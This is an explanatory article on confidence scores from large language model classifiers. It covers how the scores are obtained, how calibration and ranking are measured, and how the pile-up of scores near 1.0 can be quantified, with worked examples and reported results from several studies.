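# Confidence scores that pile up near 1.0 in large language model classifiers: what they hide about ability, and how to measure their spread

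## What is a confidence score from an LLM classifier?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It works as a classifier when it is given a passage and a list of permitted labels and responds with one of those labels. Organisations use LLM classifiers to moderate content and to grade the output of other programs. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the chance that the chosen label is correct. The label alone does not show whether a case was clear or doubtful, but a usable score lets an operator leave the clear cases to the classifier and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

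In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested several kinds of confidence score on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The prompt gives the model a sentence, such as "too much of the humor falls flat", names the two labels and asks for only the label. A competent model answers "negative" here. The confidence score for that answer depends on how it is obtained.

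### Where the number comes from

Before it writes a token, an LLM computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after the prompt about the flat humour, "negative" gets 0.90 and "positive" gets 0.02. The other 0.08 lies scattered over tokens that are not labels at all, such as the "The" that would open a full sentence. The token probability of the answer is then 0.90. That figure mixes doubt about the review with doubt about how to phrase the reply, and only the doubt about the review is of interest. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, take out the rest by normalising over the permitted labels:

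normalised score = probability of the chosen label ÷ sum of the probabilities of all permitted labels

For the film sentence, the normalised score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02) = 0.978. In the paper's tests, the normalised score beat the raw one on every model and task. The largest gain was 33.1% on AUROC, which measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

When a label has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined into one score. Xie and colleagues multiply them, which tends to give longer labels lower raw scores. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) instead takes the geometric mean, which normalizes for length.

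Services that expose these probabilities usually report them as natural logarithms, or "logprobs". Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, gives the example of a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant, with logprobs for three labels: neutral at -0.0214, positive at -4.8219 and negative at -5.6293. Exponentiating these gives probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. Dividing each by their sum, so that they add up to 1, raises "neutral" to 0.988. The change is small because the permitted labels already had nearly all the probability.

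A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, which is called verbalised confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues prompt the model for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, so a reply of "negative, 95%" becomes a score of 0.95. The model generates these digits as it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that answers given with "95%" confidence are right 95 times in 100.

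For models that reason at length before answering, it also matters whether the confidence score comes before or after the reasoning. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score written before the reasoning can only estimate whether the model will answer correctly, while a score written afterwards can take account of the label the model has chosen. The two scores can differ for the same review.

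Sampling agreement measures how often the model gives the same answer to the same prompt, without using the probabilities or a self-report. The developer sends the prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens (set by a parameter called temperature), and counts how many replies give each label. If all four replies are "negative", the score is 1.0; if three are, it is 0.75. With four replies and two labels, the score can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the method to mathematics problems with eight replies each, so the scores are multiples of one eighth, and interprets the result as a measure of consistency, not as the model's exact probability.

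In the film example, if each reply has a 0.978 chance of being "negative", four independent replies will all be "negative" about nine times in ten, giving a score of exactly 1.0 instead of 0.978. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coarse steps that come from counting a few replies by searching for the most likely replies and weighting each by its probability, but this also requires access to the probabilities.

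The same sentence and label can therefore have scores of 0.978, 0.95 and 1.0 without any error. Token probability measures how strongly the model favours a word, verbalised confidence is a number the model writes, and sampling agreement measures how stable the answer is. Testing whether any of these matches the chance of being right requires items with known labels. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, doubt that token probabilities can capture uncertainty about meaning, since grammar and word choice also affect them. This objection is strongest for long answers and weaker for a one-word label, where the choice of word is the decision.

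For comparisons between sources, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* requires the verbalised score, the token score and the record of correctness to refer to the same answer. Sampling can break a rule like this without anyone noticing. The single reply may be "negative" while most of the repeated replies are "positive", so the agreement score refers to a different label from the single reply.

### What access each source needs

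Verbalised confidence needs only the model's text. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that it cost 1.7 times as much as asking the open model Qwen3-32B for the label alone. Sampling agreement also needs only text, but four replies cost four times as much as one. Token probabilities added no cost in the same comparison, but they are available only if the service returns them.

Many services do not expose log-probabilities. Seven of the nine models tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) return none, and the newest commercial models restrict or omit them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they turn reasoning off, an option that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide, lacks. The log-probability field is always empty when developers call Claude models through OpenAI's software,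 according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google's Gemini 3.x models no longer return the values either, according to a reply to the developer J_Kvt on Google's forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Dong's example used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still read the probabilities directly.

Sampling has also become less adjustable. According to OpenAI's guide, users can't set the temperature when reasoning is on. Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models and caps higher values at 1. It also returns one answer per request, so drawing eight samples takes eight calls. To get a confidence score, many users of the leading commercial models must in practice either ask the model for a number or pay for repeated calls.

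### Confidence in the label and probability of the class

A score of 0.95 on the film sentence means a 0.95 chance that "negative" is correct. It does not mean a 0.95 chance that the review is positive. Statistical software for classifiers often expects the probability of one named class, usually the positive one, and the two quantities differ whenever the model chose the other label. Sun and colleagues give the conversion for two classes, where c is the confidence score and s the probability of the positive class:

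s = c if the label is positive, and s = 1 − c if the label is negative

A "no" at 0.95 therefore becomes a class probability of 0.05 for "yes", and a "yes" at 0.55 stays at 0.55. An analyst who skips this conversion and uses c to rank reviews by how positive they are will put high-confidence negatives next to high-confidence positives at the top of the list. Sun and colleagues argue that this confusion is partly responsible for the bad reputation of LLM confidence. They grant that the unconverted score is the right one for judging whether an answer is correct.

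Taking the larger of s and 1 − s converts a class probability back to a confidence score, so class probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both become a confidence of 0.9. This recovers the original score unless the model gave its chosen label a probability below 0.5. For example, a "negative" label with a confidence of 0.40 implies a probability of 0.60 for "positive", which contradicts the label. Such cases were rare in Sun and colleagues' data, where c was at least 0.5 for more than 97% of examples. With three or more labels, 1 − c is the total probability of all the labels the model didn't choose, and c alone doesn't determine how that total is divided among them.

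The distinction also changes how a chart looks. If a classifier has high confidence in every prediction, its class probabilities cluster near 0 and near 1, while its confidence scores cluster only near 1.

### Judging a set of scores

Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match its accuracy. If a classifier labels 100 reviews with a confidence score of 0.8 each and 80 of the labels are correct, its scores are calibrated at 0.8. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.20 at that score.

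Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such gaps in one number. The analyst sorts the items into bins by score, finds the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the items. If a classifier scores 60 reviews at 0.9 and gets 48 right, and scores 40 at 0.7 and gets 28 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Yang and colleagues caution that the result depends somewhat on how the items are binned. They use 20 bins, while Xie and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of items in each.

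AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct answers have scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.90 and 0.60. Of the four pairs, three are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

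Operators use the scores for selective prediction, which means acting on labels that score at or above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of items the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. If a threshold of 0.9 keeps 150 of 200 reviews and three of those 150 labels are wrong, coverage is 75% and risk is 2%.

Two models can have similar AUROCs but very different ECEs. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Xie and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.817 for Qwen3 4B and 0.826 for GLM4 9B, both open models, but ECEs of 0.149 and 0.037. The two models ranked their own answers about equally well, but Qwen3's confidence scores were much further from its actual accuracy.

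A classifier's scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews, gets 90 right, and gives every label a score of 0.90. All the items fall into one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. But all 900 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold accepts either all the reviews or none. Yang and colleagues describe such a constant score as perfectly calibrated "but barely informative", and Finlay and colleagues give the same warning about reporting ECE alone.

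In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5-nano gave near-constant confidence, and only 62.3% of its labels on BoolQ were correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder case of this problem, in which a model's confidence on some data sets was much the same for right and wrong answers.

A classifier can also be badly calibrated even when its scores perfectly separate correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose 50 correct labels all have a score of 0.99 and 50 wrong ones all have 0.98. The AUROC is 1.0, and accepting only labels that score at least 0.99 would remove every error. But accuracy is 0.50 and mean confidence is 0.985, so the ECE with ten equal-width bins is 0.485. Scores that span only a hundredth of the scale can still give an operator all the information needed to identify errors, as long as they aren't rounded to the same value.

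### The pile at the top

When confidence scores are saturated, most of their histogram is empty. There may be a few items between 0.5 and 0.8, then a few tall bars at round values such as 0.9 and 0.95, or a single bar at the right-hand edge. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that verbalised scores were mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that the models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' film-review test, more than half of Qwen3-32B's verbalised scores were exactly 0.95.

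A pile of confidence scores near 1.0 can come from an able model, an easy task or uninformative scores. A histogram of the scores can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which labels were correct. If two classifiers each give every review a score of 0.99, their histograms are identical even if one is right 99% of the time and the other 70%. The first might be an able model, or an ordinary one labeling reviews so blunt that any model would get them right. The second classifier's scores have little to do with its accuracy.

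## How can the spread of confidence scores be measured?

A histogram can show that scores are crowded, but comparing two classifiers, or one classifier before and after a prompt change, requires a numerical measure of spread. Researchers use several, and the choice of measure can change which of two sets of scores counts as more varied.

An invented data set makes the differences easy to see. It has 1,000 items and two permitted labels. Classifiers A and B each label 800 of the items correctly, but their confidence scores look nothing alike:

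| Classifier | Score | Items | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 900 | 740 |
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 0.95 | 400 | 380 |
| B | 0.8 | 300 | 240 |
| B | 0.65 | 200 | 130 |
| B | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

Measures of spread, like the histogram, take no account of the last column.

### Counting the values

The simplest measure is the number of distinct values, V. Its minimum is 1, when every item has the same score. Its maximum is the number of items or the number of values the scale allows, whichever is smaller. V is 2 for A and 4 for B.

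Yang and colleagues use V and the variance to measure the "informativeness" of scores. They reason that useful scores should vary, because a model makes mistakes and no method can predict all of them. They also call the effectiveness of these measures debatable.

A weakness of V is that it counts a value that occurs once as much as a value that occurs 900 times. If one of A's scores changed from 1.0 to 0.97, V would rise from 2 to 3, although 899 scores would still be exactly 1.0.

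### Shares of the most common values

The top-k share corrects for this by measuring how much of the data set the favourite values take up:

top-k share = (number of items with one of the k most common scores) ÷ (number of items)

The top-k share is the fraction of scores that fall on the k most common values. It runs from just above 0 to 1, and a higher share means less spread. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports the share for the top one and top three values for six LLMs, while Merdjanovska and colleagues report it for the top five. A larger k can hide differences between classifiers. The top-one share is 0.90 for classifier A and 0.40 for classifier B, but the top-three shares are 1.00 and 0.90, and the top-five share is 1.00 for both because neither uses more than four values.

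The number of values a scale allows also sets a minimum for the top-five share. If a scale has only ten values, the five most common must hold at least half the items. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced a 0–100 scale with a 0–9 scale, the average top-five share of Qwen3-32B's verbalised scores rose from 92% to 99%, while their measure of selective prediction barely changed (0.713 against 0.716). Agreement among four sampled replies allows fewer than five scores, so the top-five share is 100% for any model.

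### The chance of a tie

A related measure takes account of all the shares and needs no choice of k. Write p for the share of items at each distinct value, and add up the squares:

tie probability = sum of p² over all distinct values

Squaring the share of items at each score and adding the results gives the chance that two items drawn at random (with replacement) have the same score. For A it is 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82, and for B it is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30. The maximum is 1, and the minimum is 1/V, when all V distinct scores are equally common. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

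The inverse, 1 ÷ (tie probability), is easier to interpret. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) call it the effective number of equally used levels in *The Format is the Filter*. It is 1.22 for A and 3.33 for B, so B's four values are equivalent to a little over three equally common ones, and A's two values to hardly more than one.

Gondara and colleagues studied LLM judges' ratings of text quality rather than confidence scores, but the same calculations apply to both. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated 15,406 responses from 0 to 100 and used 37 distinct values. The four most common (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70.2% of the ratings, and the effective number of levels was only 7.0, so counting distinct values would overstate the variety about fivefold.

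### Variance of the scores

None of the measures so far depends on how far apart the values are. A's scores could be 1.0 and 0.9 or 1.0 and 0.1, and every figure above would stay the same. The variance of the scores does depend on distance:

score variance = average of (score − mean score)² over all items

A's mean score is 0.99, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.0009. B's mean is 0.80, and its variance is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.0225, which is 25 times as large. The square roots, 0.03 and 0.15, are the standard deviations. These are probably better to report because they are in the same units as the scores.

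The variance of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, which occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. Confidence scores on a two-label task normally lie between 0.5 and 1, which lowers the maximum to 0.0625. The mean can lower it further, because the variance of such scores with mean m can't exceed (1 − m)(m − 0.5). That limit is 0.0049 for A, whose scores average 0.99, and 0.06 for B. Part of the gap between the two variances therefore comes from A's high mean.

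Yang and colleagues choose the variance because it equals the resolution term of the Brier score when scores are perfectly calibrated. This does not establish whether the variance is a good guide for uncalibrated scores.

### Entropy of the histogram

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the items are distributed over the bars of a histogram. With b for the share of items in each bar, the formula is:

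entropy = −(sum of b × log b over all non-empty bars)

Entropy is 0 when all the items are in one bar and reaches its maximum, log K, when K bars hold equal shares. If each distinct score has its own bar, the entropy is 0.33 nats for set A and 1.28 nats for set B with natural logarithms, or 0.47 bits and 1.85 bits with base-2 logarithms. An entropy reported without its unit is ambiguous, because the value in bits is 1.44 times the value in nats.

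The maximum entropy depends on the number of bars too. Dai and Wang use one bar for each whole number from 0 to 100, so their maximum is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. A histogram with ten bars has a maximum of 3.32 bits.

A reader can check a published entropy against the published shares of each score, because merging scores into groups never raises the entropy. Dai and Wang report that on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common score to 66.1% of the questions and its top three scores to 91.5%. Grouping the scores into the most common one, the next two and the rest gives shares of 0.661, 0.254 and 0.085, which have an entropy of 1.20 bits. The entropy of the full set must be at least that high, but the paper lists 0.98 bits, and its shares are easier to trust than its entropies.

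### Acceptance levels

Sun and colleagues adapt the count and the entropy to selective prediction. From the confidence q = max(s, 1 − s), where s is the class probability, they compute two figures:

acceptance-level count = number of distinct values of q, rounded to four decimals

acceptance-level entropy = entropy of q over 20 equal bins between 0.5 and 1, in nats

The count of acceptance levels is at least 1 and equals the number of thresholds at which the set of accepted items can change. The entropy ranges from 0 to log 20, about 3.0 nats. A has two acceptance levels and an entropy of 0.33, while B has four levels and an entropy of 1.28. These match the earlier figures because Sun and colleagues' bins, at 0.025 wide, are narrow enough to put each distinct value from A and B in its own bin.

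The conversion to q matters when an analyst has stored class probabilities. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o-mini's output had four distinct class probabilities but only two acceptance levels, because a "yes" and a "no" of equal confidence lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Skipping the conversion distorts variance even more. Suppose a classifier gives 0.95 confidence to every label and answers "yes" to half the items. Its confidence scores have a variance of 0, but its class probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, with a variance of 0.2025, nine times that of B's scores.

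Entropy is useful because the count of acceptance levels can be high even when the scores are close together. For example, 1,000 scores spaced evenly from 0.98 to 1.00 have 201 acceptance levels after rounding to four decimals, far more than B has. But all the scores fall in the last of the 20 bins, so the entropy is 0. The variance also reflects the narrow range, at about 0.00003.

### Two readings of "variance over bins"

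The phrase "the variance over the bins" has two natural readings, which give opposite answers when used as a single-number measure of a histogram's variety.

The variance of a confidence histogram can mean two things. The first is the variance of the scores, calculated from the bin midpoints, with each midpoint weighted by its bin's share of the items. This number rises as the scores spread out. The second is the variance of the bar heights, which is high when a few bins hold most of the items, falls as the scores spread out, and reaches 0 when all the bars are the same height.

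The variance of the bar heights has a short formula. With K bins, the shares b add up to 1, so their mean is 1/K. The variance is the mean of the squared shares minus the square of the mean:

variance of bin shares = (sum of b²)/K − 1/K²

We can divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, each including its lower edge, with the last also including 1.0. Both of A's values fall in the top bin, so the squared fractions of scores in each bin sum to 1, and the variance of the fractions is 1/10 − 1/100 = 0.09. This is the maximum for ten bins, and a classifier that gave every input the same score would also reach it. B's values fall in four bins, with a sum of squares of 0.30, so its variance is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.

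The two readings therefore rank the classifiers in opposite orders:

| | A | B | As spread grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the scores | 0.0009 | 0.0225 | rises |
| Variance of the bin shares, ten bins | 0.09 | 0.02 | falls |

Anyone who uses the variance of the bar heights to measure diversity will conclude that A's scores are more than four times as varied as B's.

By default, many statistics packages calculate variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, which changes 0.09 and 0.02 to 0.10 and 0.022. If the analyst uses the number of items in each bin instead of the share, A's variance becomes 90,000 and grows with the square of the size of the data set.

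A recent training method uses the variance of bin shares under another name. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, train a language model to write varied confidence scores. Part of the reward for each score is:

reward = 1 − K × (share of all scores in the same bin)

The reward is higher for scores in sparse bins than for scores in crowded ones. The paper calls this an entropy reward, but the formula has no logarithm. Averaged over a set of scores, the reward is 1 − K × (sum of b²), which equals −K² times the variance of the bin shares, so training that raises this average lowers the variance. With ten bins, the average is −9 for A and −2 for B.

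In practice, the method clips each reward at a minimum of −1 so that very crowded bins don't dominate. This greatly shrinks the difference between A and B, whose averages become −1.0 and −0.9. The unclipped formula measures spread better, even if the clipped version works better for training.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach add a second reward, which gives each score 1 − 2 × (share of scores within a small distance of it). If that distance is smaller than the gaps between distinct values, the average reward over a set is 1 − 2 × (tie probability), which is −0.64 for A and 0.40 for B.

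### How much the bins matter

With ten bins, A's two scores, 0.9 and 1.0, both fall in the top bin. If each bin included its upper edge but not its lower one, 0.9 would fall in the bin below, and A's variance of bin shares would drop from 0.09 to 0.072. This problem is common with verbalised scores because they are often round numbers, and analysts put bin edges at round numbers.

The number of bins has a larger effect. The maximum variance of bin shares is (K − 1)/K², which shrinks as K grows, so a figure from ten bins and a figure from twenty aren't comparable. Dividing by the maximum gives a scaled version that always runs from 0 to 1:

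scaled variance of bin shares = (K × (sum of b²) − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

| Bins from 0 to 1 | Maximum | A | B | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, including lower edges | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.0200 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 10, including upper edges | 0.0900 | 0.0720 | 0.0200 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 20, including lower edges | 0.0475 | 0.0385 | 0.0125 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 100, including lower edges | 0.0099 | 0.0081 | 0.0029 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

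Without scaling, A appears less than half as concentrated with twenty bins as with ten, although its scores haven't changed. The scaled figures change less, and they approach the tie probabilities, 0.82 and 0.30, as the bins narrow. For scores with only a few distinct values, the tie probability gives the same information without bins.

Wide bins can also make a coarse set of scores look perfectly varied. Suppose a model uses only the ten values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, each equally often. With ten bins, every bar has the same height and the variance of the shares is 0. With a hundred bins, ninety of the bars are empty. Rodriguez and Rohrbach plot their models' scores on a set of mathematics problems both ways. The hundred-bin plot shows that models trained by earlier methods to state their confidence use only single-decimal values.

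Equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of items, can be sensible for calibration, but they can't measure spread. Each bin holds the same share of items by design, so the variance of the shares is 0 and their entropy is at its maximum whatever the scores are. A's scores also won't fit such bins without arbitrary choices, because 900 identical scores would have to be split across nine bins.

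Crowding also makes the ECE more sensitive to the choice of bins. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU twice from the same answers, and got 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. When the model used a scale of 0 to 20, its scores were less crowded and the two methods gave similar values, 0.054 and 0.048.

### What bin shares leave out

Bin shares, and every measure built from them, depend on how many items are in each bin but not on where the bins are, and finer bins don't fix this. Suppose one classifier gives half its items 0.95 and half 0.85, and another gives half 0.95 and half 0.05. Both have two values, a top-one share of 0.50, an entropy of 0.69 nats and, with ten bins, a variance of bin shares of 0.04. Yet a score of 0.85 means "probably right" and a score of 0.05 means "almost certainly wrong". Score variance separates the two classifiers,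 at 0.0025 for the first and 0.2025 for the second.

The score variance fails in a different way, because it is highest when the scores sit at the two ends of the range, even if they take only two distinct values. A classifier that gives half its items 1.0 and the other half 0.5 has a variance of 0.0625, nearly three times B's, although it uses only two distinct scores and B uses four. An operator who wanted finer control over which items to accept would prefer B.

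Measures of spread, including the variance, also don't show whether the scores are high or low. A classifier that gives every item 0.5 has the same count, shares, entropy and variance as one that gives every item 1.0. Both sets of scores are completely concentrated, but only the second is saturated. The analyst can tell them apart by checking the mean or the most common value.

### Rounding and sample size

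The number of distinct values depends on how many decimals the analyst keeps. Scores of 0.9688, 0.9712 and 0.9741 are three values at four decimals but one value at two. Without rounding, nearly every item may have its own token probability, partly because of tiny differences in computer arithmetic. Sun and colleagues therefore round to four decimals, the finest step at which they expect an operator to set a threshold.

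But rounding affects some parts of the scale more than others, and near 1.0 it can merge many distinct scores. For example, 0.99996 and 0.99999 both round to 1.0000 at four decimals. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment, converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts back. With a constant of 4, the two scores become about 0.926 and 0.947. The number of distinct rounded values rises from one to two, even though scaling has kept the scores in the same order and added no information.

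Sun and colleagues found this effect in real scores. On the two models whose token probabilities they could read, between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99. Temperature scaling raised the lowest count of acceptance levels among these sets from 24 to 46. In one example with scores rounded to two decimals, it raised the count from 10 to 30. An operator who stored the exact scores would have had the same choice of thresholds before and after scaling. A difference in counts may therefore come from how the scores are rounded, so reports should give the number of decimals alongside the count.

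The number of distinct scores observed depends on sample size because small samples can miss rare scores. If a model gives a certain score to one item in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once in n items is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 items and 63% for 1,000. Gondara and colleagues tested this effect by drawing random thirds of their 15,406 responses. DeepSeek's count of distinct ratings fell from 37 to an average of 28.0, and those of the other two judges fell from 33 to 27.8, so the difference between the judges almost disappeared. The effective number of levels changed by at most 0.01.

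A data set can't produce more distinct scores than it has items, which can limit the count for finely graded scores. Sun and colleagues tested each model on at most 300 items per data set, so no method could have had more than 300 acceptance levels. The largest count they report is 282, and it would probably have been higher with more items. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, a score that uses token probabilities had 630 distinct values on 872 film-review sentences and 2,227 on 8,604 pairs of search queries and products. Either the task or the data set size could explain the difference, and the counts alone can't show which.

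The effective number of levels stays stable as the sample grows only if a few values dominate. If all 300 items in a test have different scores, the tie probability is 1/300 and the effective number of levels is 300. With 3,000 items that all have different scores, it would be 3,000. Fixed bins work better for scores like these, despite their faults, because the share of items in a wide bin stabilizes quickly as the sample grows.

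### Which measures to report

A short set of numbers is needed to describe the spread, because no single one covers distance, evenness and position on the scale. The mean and standard deviation show where the scores lie and how far apart they are. The most common value and its share of the scores show how large the main pile is. The effective number of levels shows how evenly the rest are distributed, without requiring a choice of bins. The number of distinct values is also worth including because it is easy to understand, provided that the number of items and the rounding are reported with it. Gondara and colleagues also ask for the size of the data set alongside any such count.

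For A and B, that gives:

| 1,000 items, scores rounded to two decimals | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Most common value and its share | 1.00 (90%) | 0.95 (40%) |
| Effective number of levels | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Distinct values | 2 | 4 |

For nearly continuous scores, the acceptance-level entropy can replace the effective number of levels, as long as the analyst states the range, the number of bins and the unit. The variance of bin shares adds little to these figures, and readers can easily mistake it for a measure of spread, when a higher value means the scores are more concentrated. Anyone who reports it should call it a measure of concentration and give the number of bins. Sun and colleagues also recommend reporting a measure of ranking next to any measure of spread, since random numbers would do very well on every measure of variety.

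## How concentrated are the scores in practice?

In published tests, a single value often makes up a third to two-thirds of a model's verbalised scores. Many real models therefore fall roughly between the invented classifiers B (40%) and A (90%), and a few are more concentrated than A. Several of the largest tests use question answering, where the possible answers change with every question, rather than classification, where every item has the same list of possible labels. A confidence score means the same thing in both settings, but the size of the pile on exam questions doesn't show how large it will be on a labelling task.

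### Classification tasks

Merdjanovska and colleagues got only eight distinct scores from Qwen3-32B on the 872 film-review sentences of SST-2: 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. More than half of the sentences received 0.95, and none received 0.80 or 1.00.

They repeated the test on three larger data sets. SST-5 has 2,210 film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, the Yahoo! Answers set has 6,000 questions to sort into ten topics, and the Amazon set has 8,604 pairs of a search query and a product to sort into four grades of relevance. Qwen3-32B used at most 12 distinct scores on any of them. The Amazon set has almost ten times as many items as SST-2, so the low number of distinct scores can't be due to a small sample.

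The scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, were slightly more concentrated than those from Qwen3-32B. Averaged over the four data sets, Claude's five most common scores covered 96% of the items, compared with 92% for Qwen. When the models reasoned before answering, these shares fell only to 90% and 89%, respectively. The scores also matched accuracy poorly, with an average ECE of 0.184 for Claude and 0.235 for Qwen without reasoning.

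Sun and colleagues tested more models on simpler tasks. They asked nine LLMs for yes/no decisions on BoolQ, MNLI and the biomedical question set PubMedQA, and kept 25 combinations of model and data set. The median combination had six acceptance levels, and its most common level covered 58% of the test items. The median acceptance-level entropy was 1.1 nats, a little below classifier B's 1.28 and well above A's 0.33.

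GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave near-constant scores and so had a single acceptance level on all three data sets. Its accuracy on each was between 62% and 66%. A program that always answered "positive" would do about as well, because the positive class makes up 62% to 66% of these data sets. The model may therefore have given every item the same label as well as nearly the same score.

GPT-5-nano behaved very differently in a test by Circo (2026), in *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?* The model read 500 short hospital reports of injuries and chose one of 26 codes for the injured body part. It also wrote a brief reason and a confidence from 0 to 1. Circo recorded the token probability of each code as well, which gives two scores for every label:

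| Score | Verbalised: items | Verbalised: correct | Token probability: items | Token probability: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 239 | 98% | 434 | 92% |
| Above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 132 | 90% | 24 | 62% |
| Above 0.7, up to 0.8 | 50 | 64% | 15 | 67% |
| 0.7 or below | 79 | 62% | 27 | 37% |

The model chose the right code for 86% of the reports. Fewer than half of its verbalised scores were above 0.9, and almost all the labels with those scores were correct. High scores like these are useful because they mark the labels that are more likely to be correct. The constant scores that Sun and colleagues found therefore look more like a product of their set-up than a fixed trait of GPT-5-nano.

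Circo's bins include their upper edges, so a score of exactly 0.9 falls in the second-highest bin. Many of the verbalised scores in the second row are probably exactly 0.9, since their average is 0.89.

None of these three studies tested content moderation, where harmful posts are usually a small minority. In Sun and colleagues' data, 62% to 66% of items belong to the positive class. The three studies don't show how scores behave when one class is rare.

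### Question answering

Dai and Wang put three sets of questions to six LLMs: 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 mathematical word problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). These are the averages over the three sets:

| Model | Most common score (share) | Top-three share | Distinct scores | Accuracy | Accuracy at the most common score |
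|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 79% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 68% | 71% |

Some of these averages differ by up to four points from the paper's figures for the separate data sets, but the pattern is the same in both.

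The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 permitted values. Between 89% and 97% of the scores were multiples of five. The middle 90% of scores spanned only 12.4 points of the scale for GPT-5.2, the widest range of the six models, and 6.9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The last column shows that a model's most common score is of little help in predicting whether its answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it gave a score of 100, only slightly above its overall accuracy. The other models were also only a few points more accurate at their most common score than overall.

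The piles didn't shrink on harder questions, so an easy task can't be the reason for them, though easy tasks can produce piles of high scores. All six models were less accurate on GSM8K and TruthfulQA than on MMLU, yet each gave its most common score slightly more often on those two sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 82% on MMLU, 75% on GSM8K and 70% on TruthfulQA, while its share of 100s was 66.1%, 69.2% and 69.8%, respectively.

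The table leaves out the paper's AUROCs because, like its entropies, they conflict with its shares. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 661 of its 1,000 answers a score of 100, and 83% of those were right, so about 112 wrong answers had the top score. Its overall accuracy was 82%, so 180 answers were wrong, and about 68 of them had lower scores. Even if those 68 all ranked below every right answer, the AUROC would be about 0.59, because the other 112 can at best tie with right answers. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.63 and 0.64 on the other two data sets, but the paper reports an average of 0.79.

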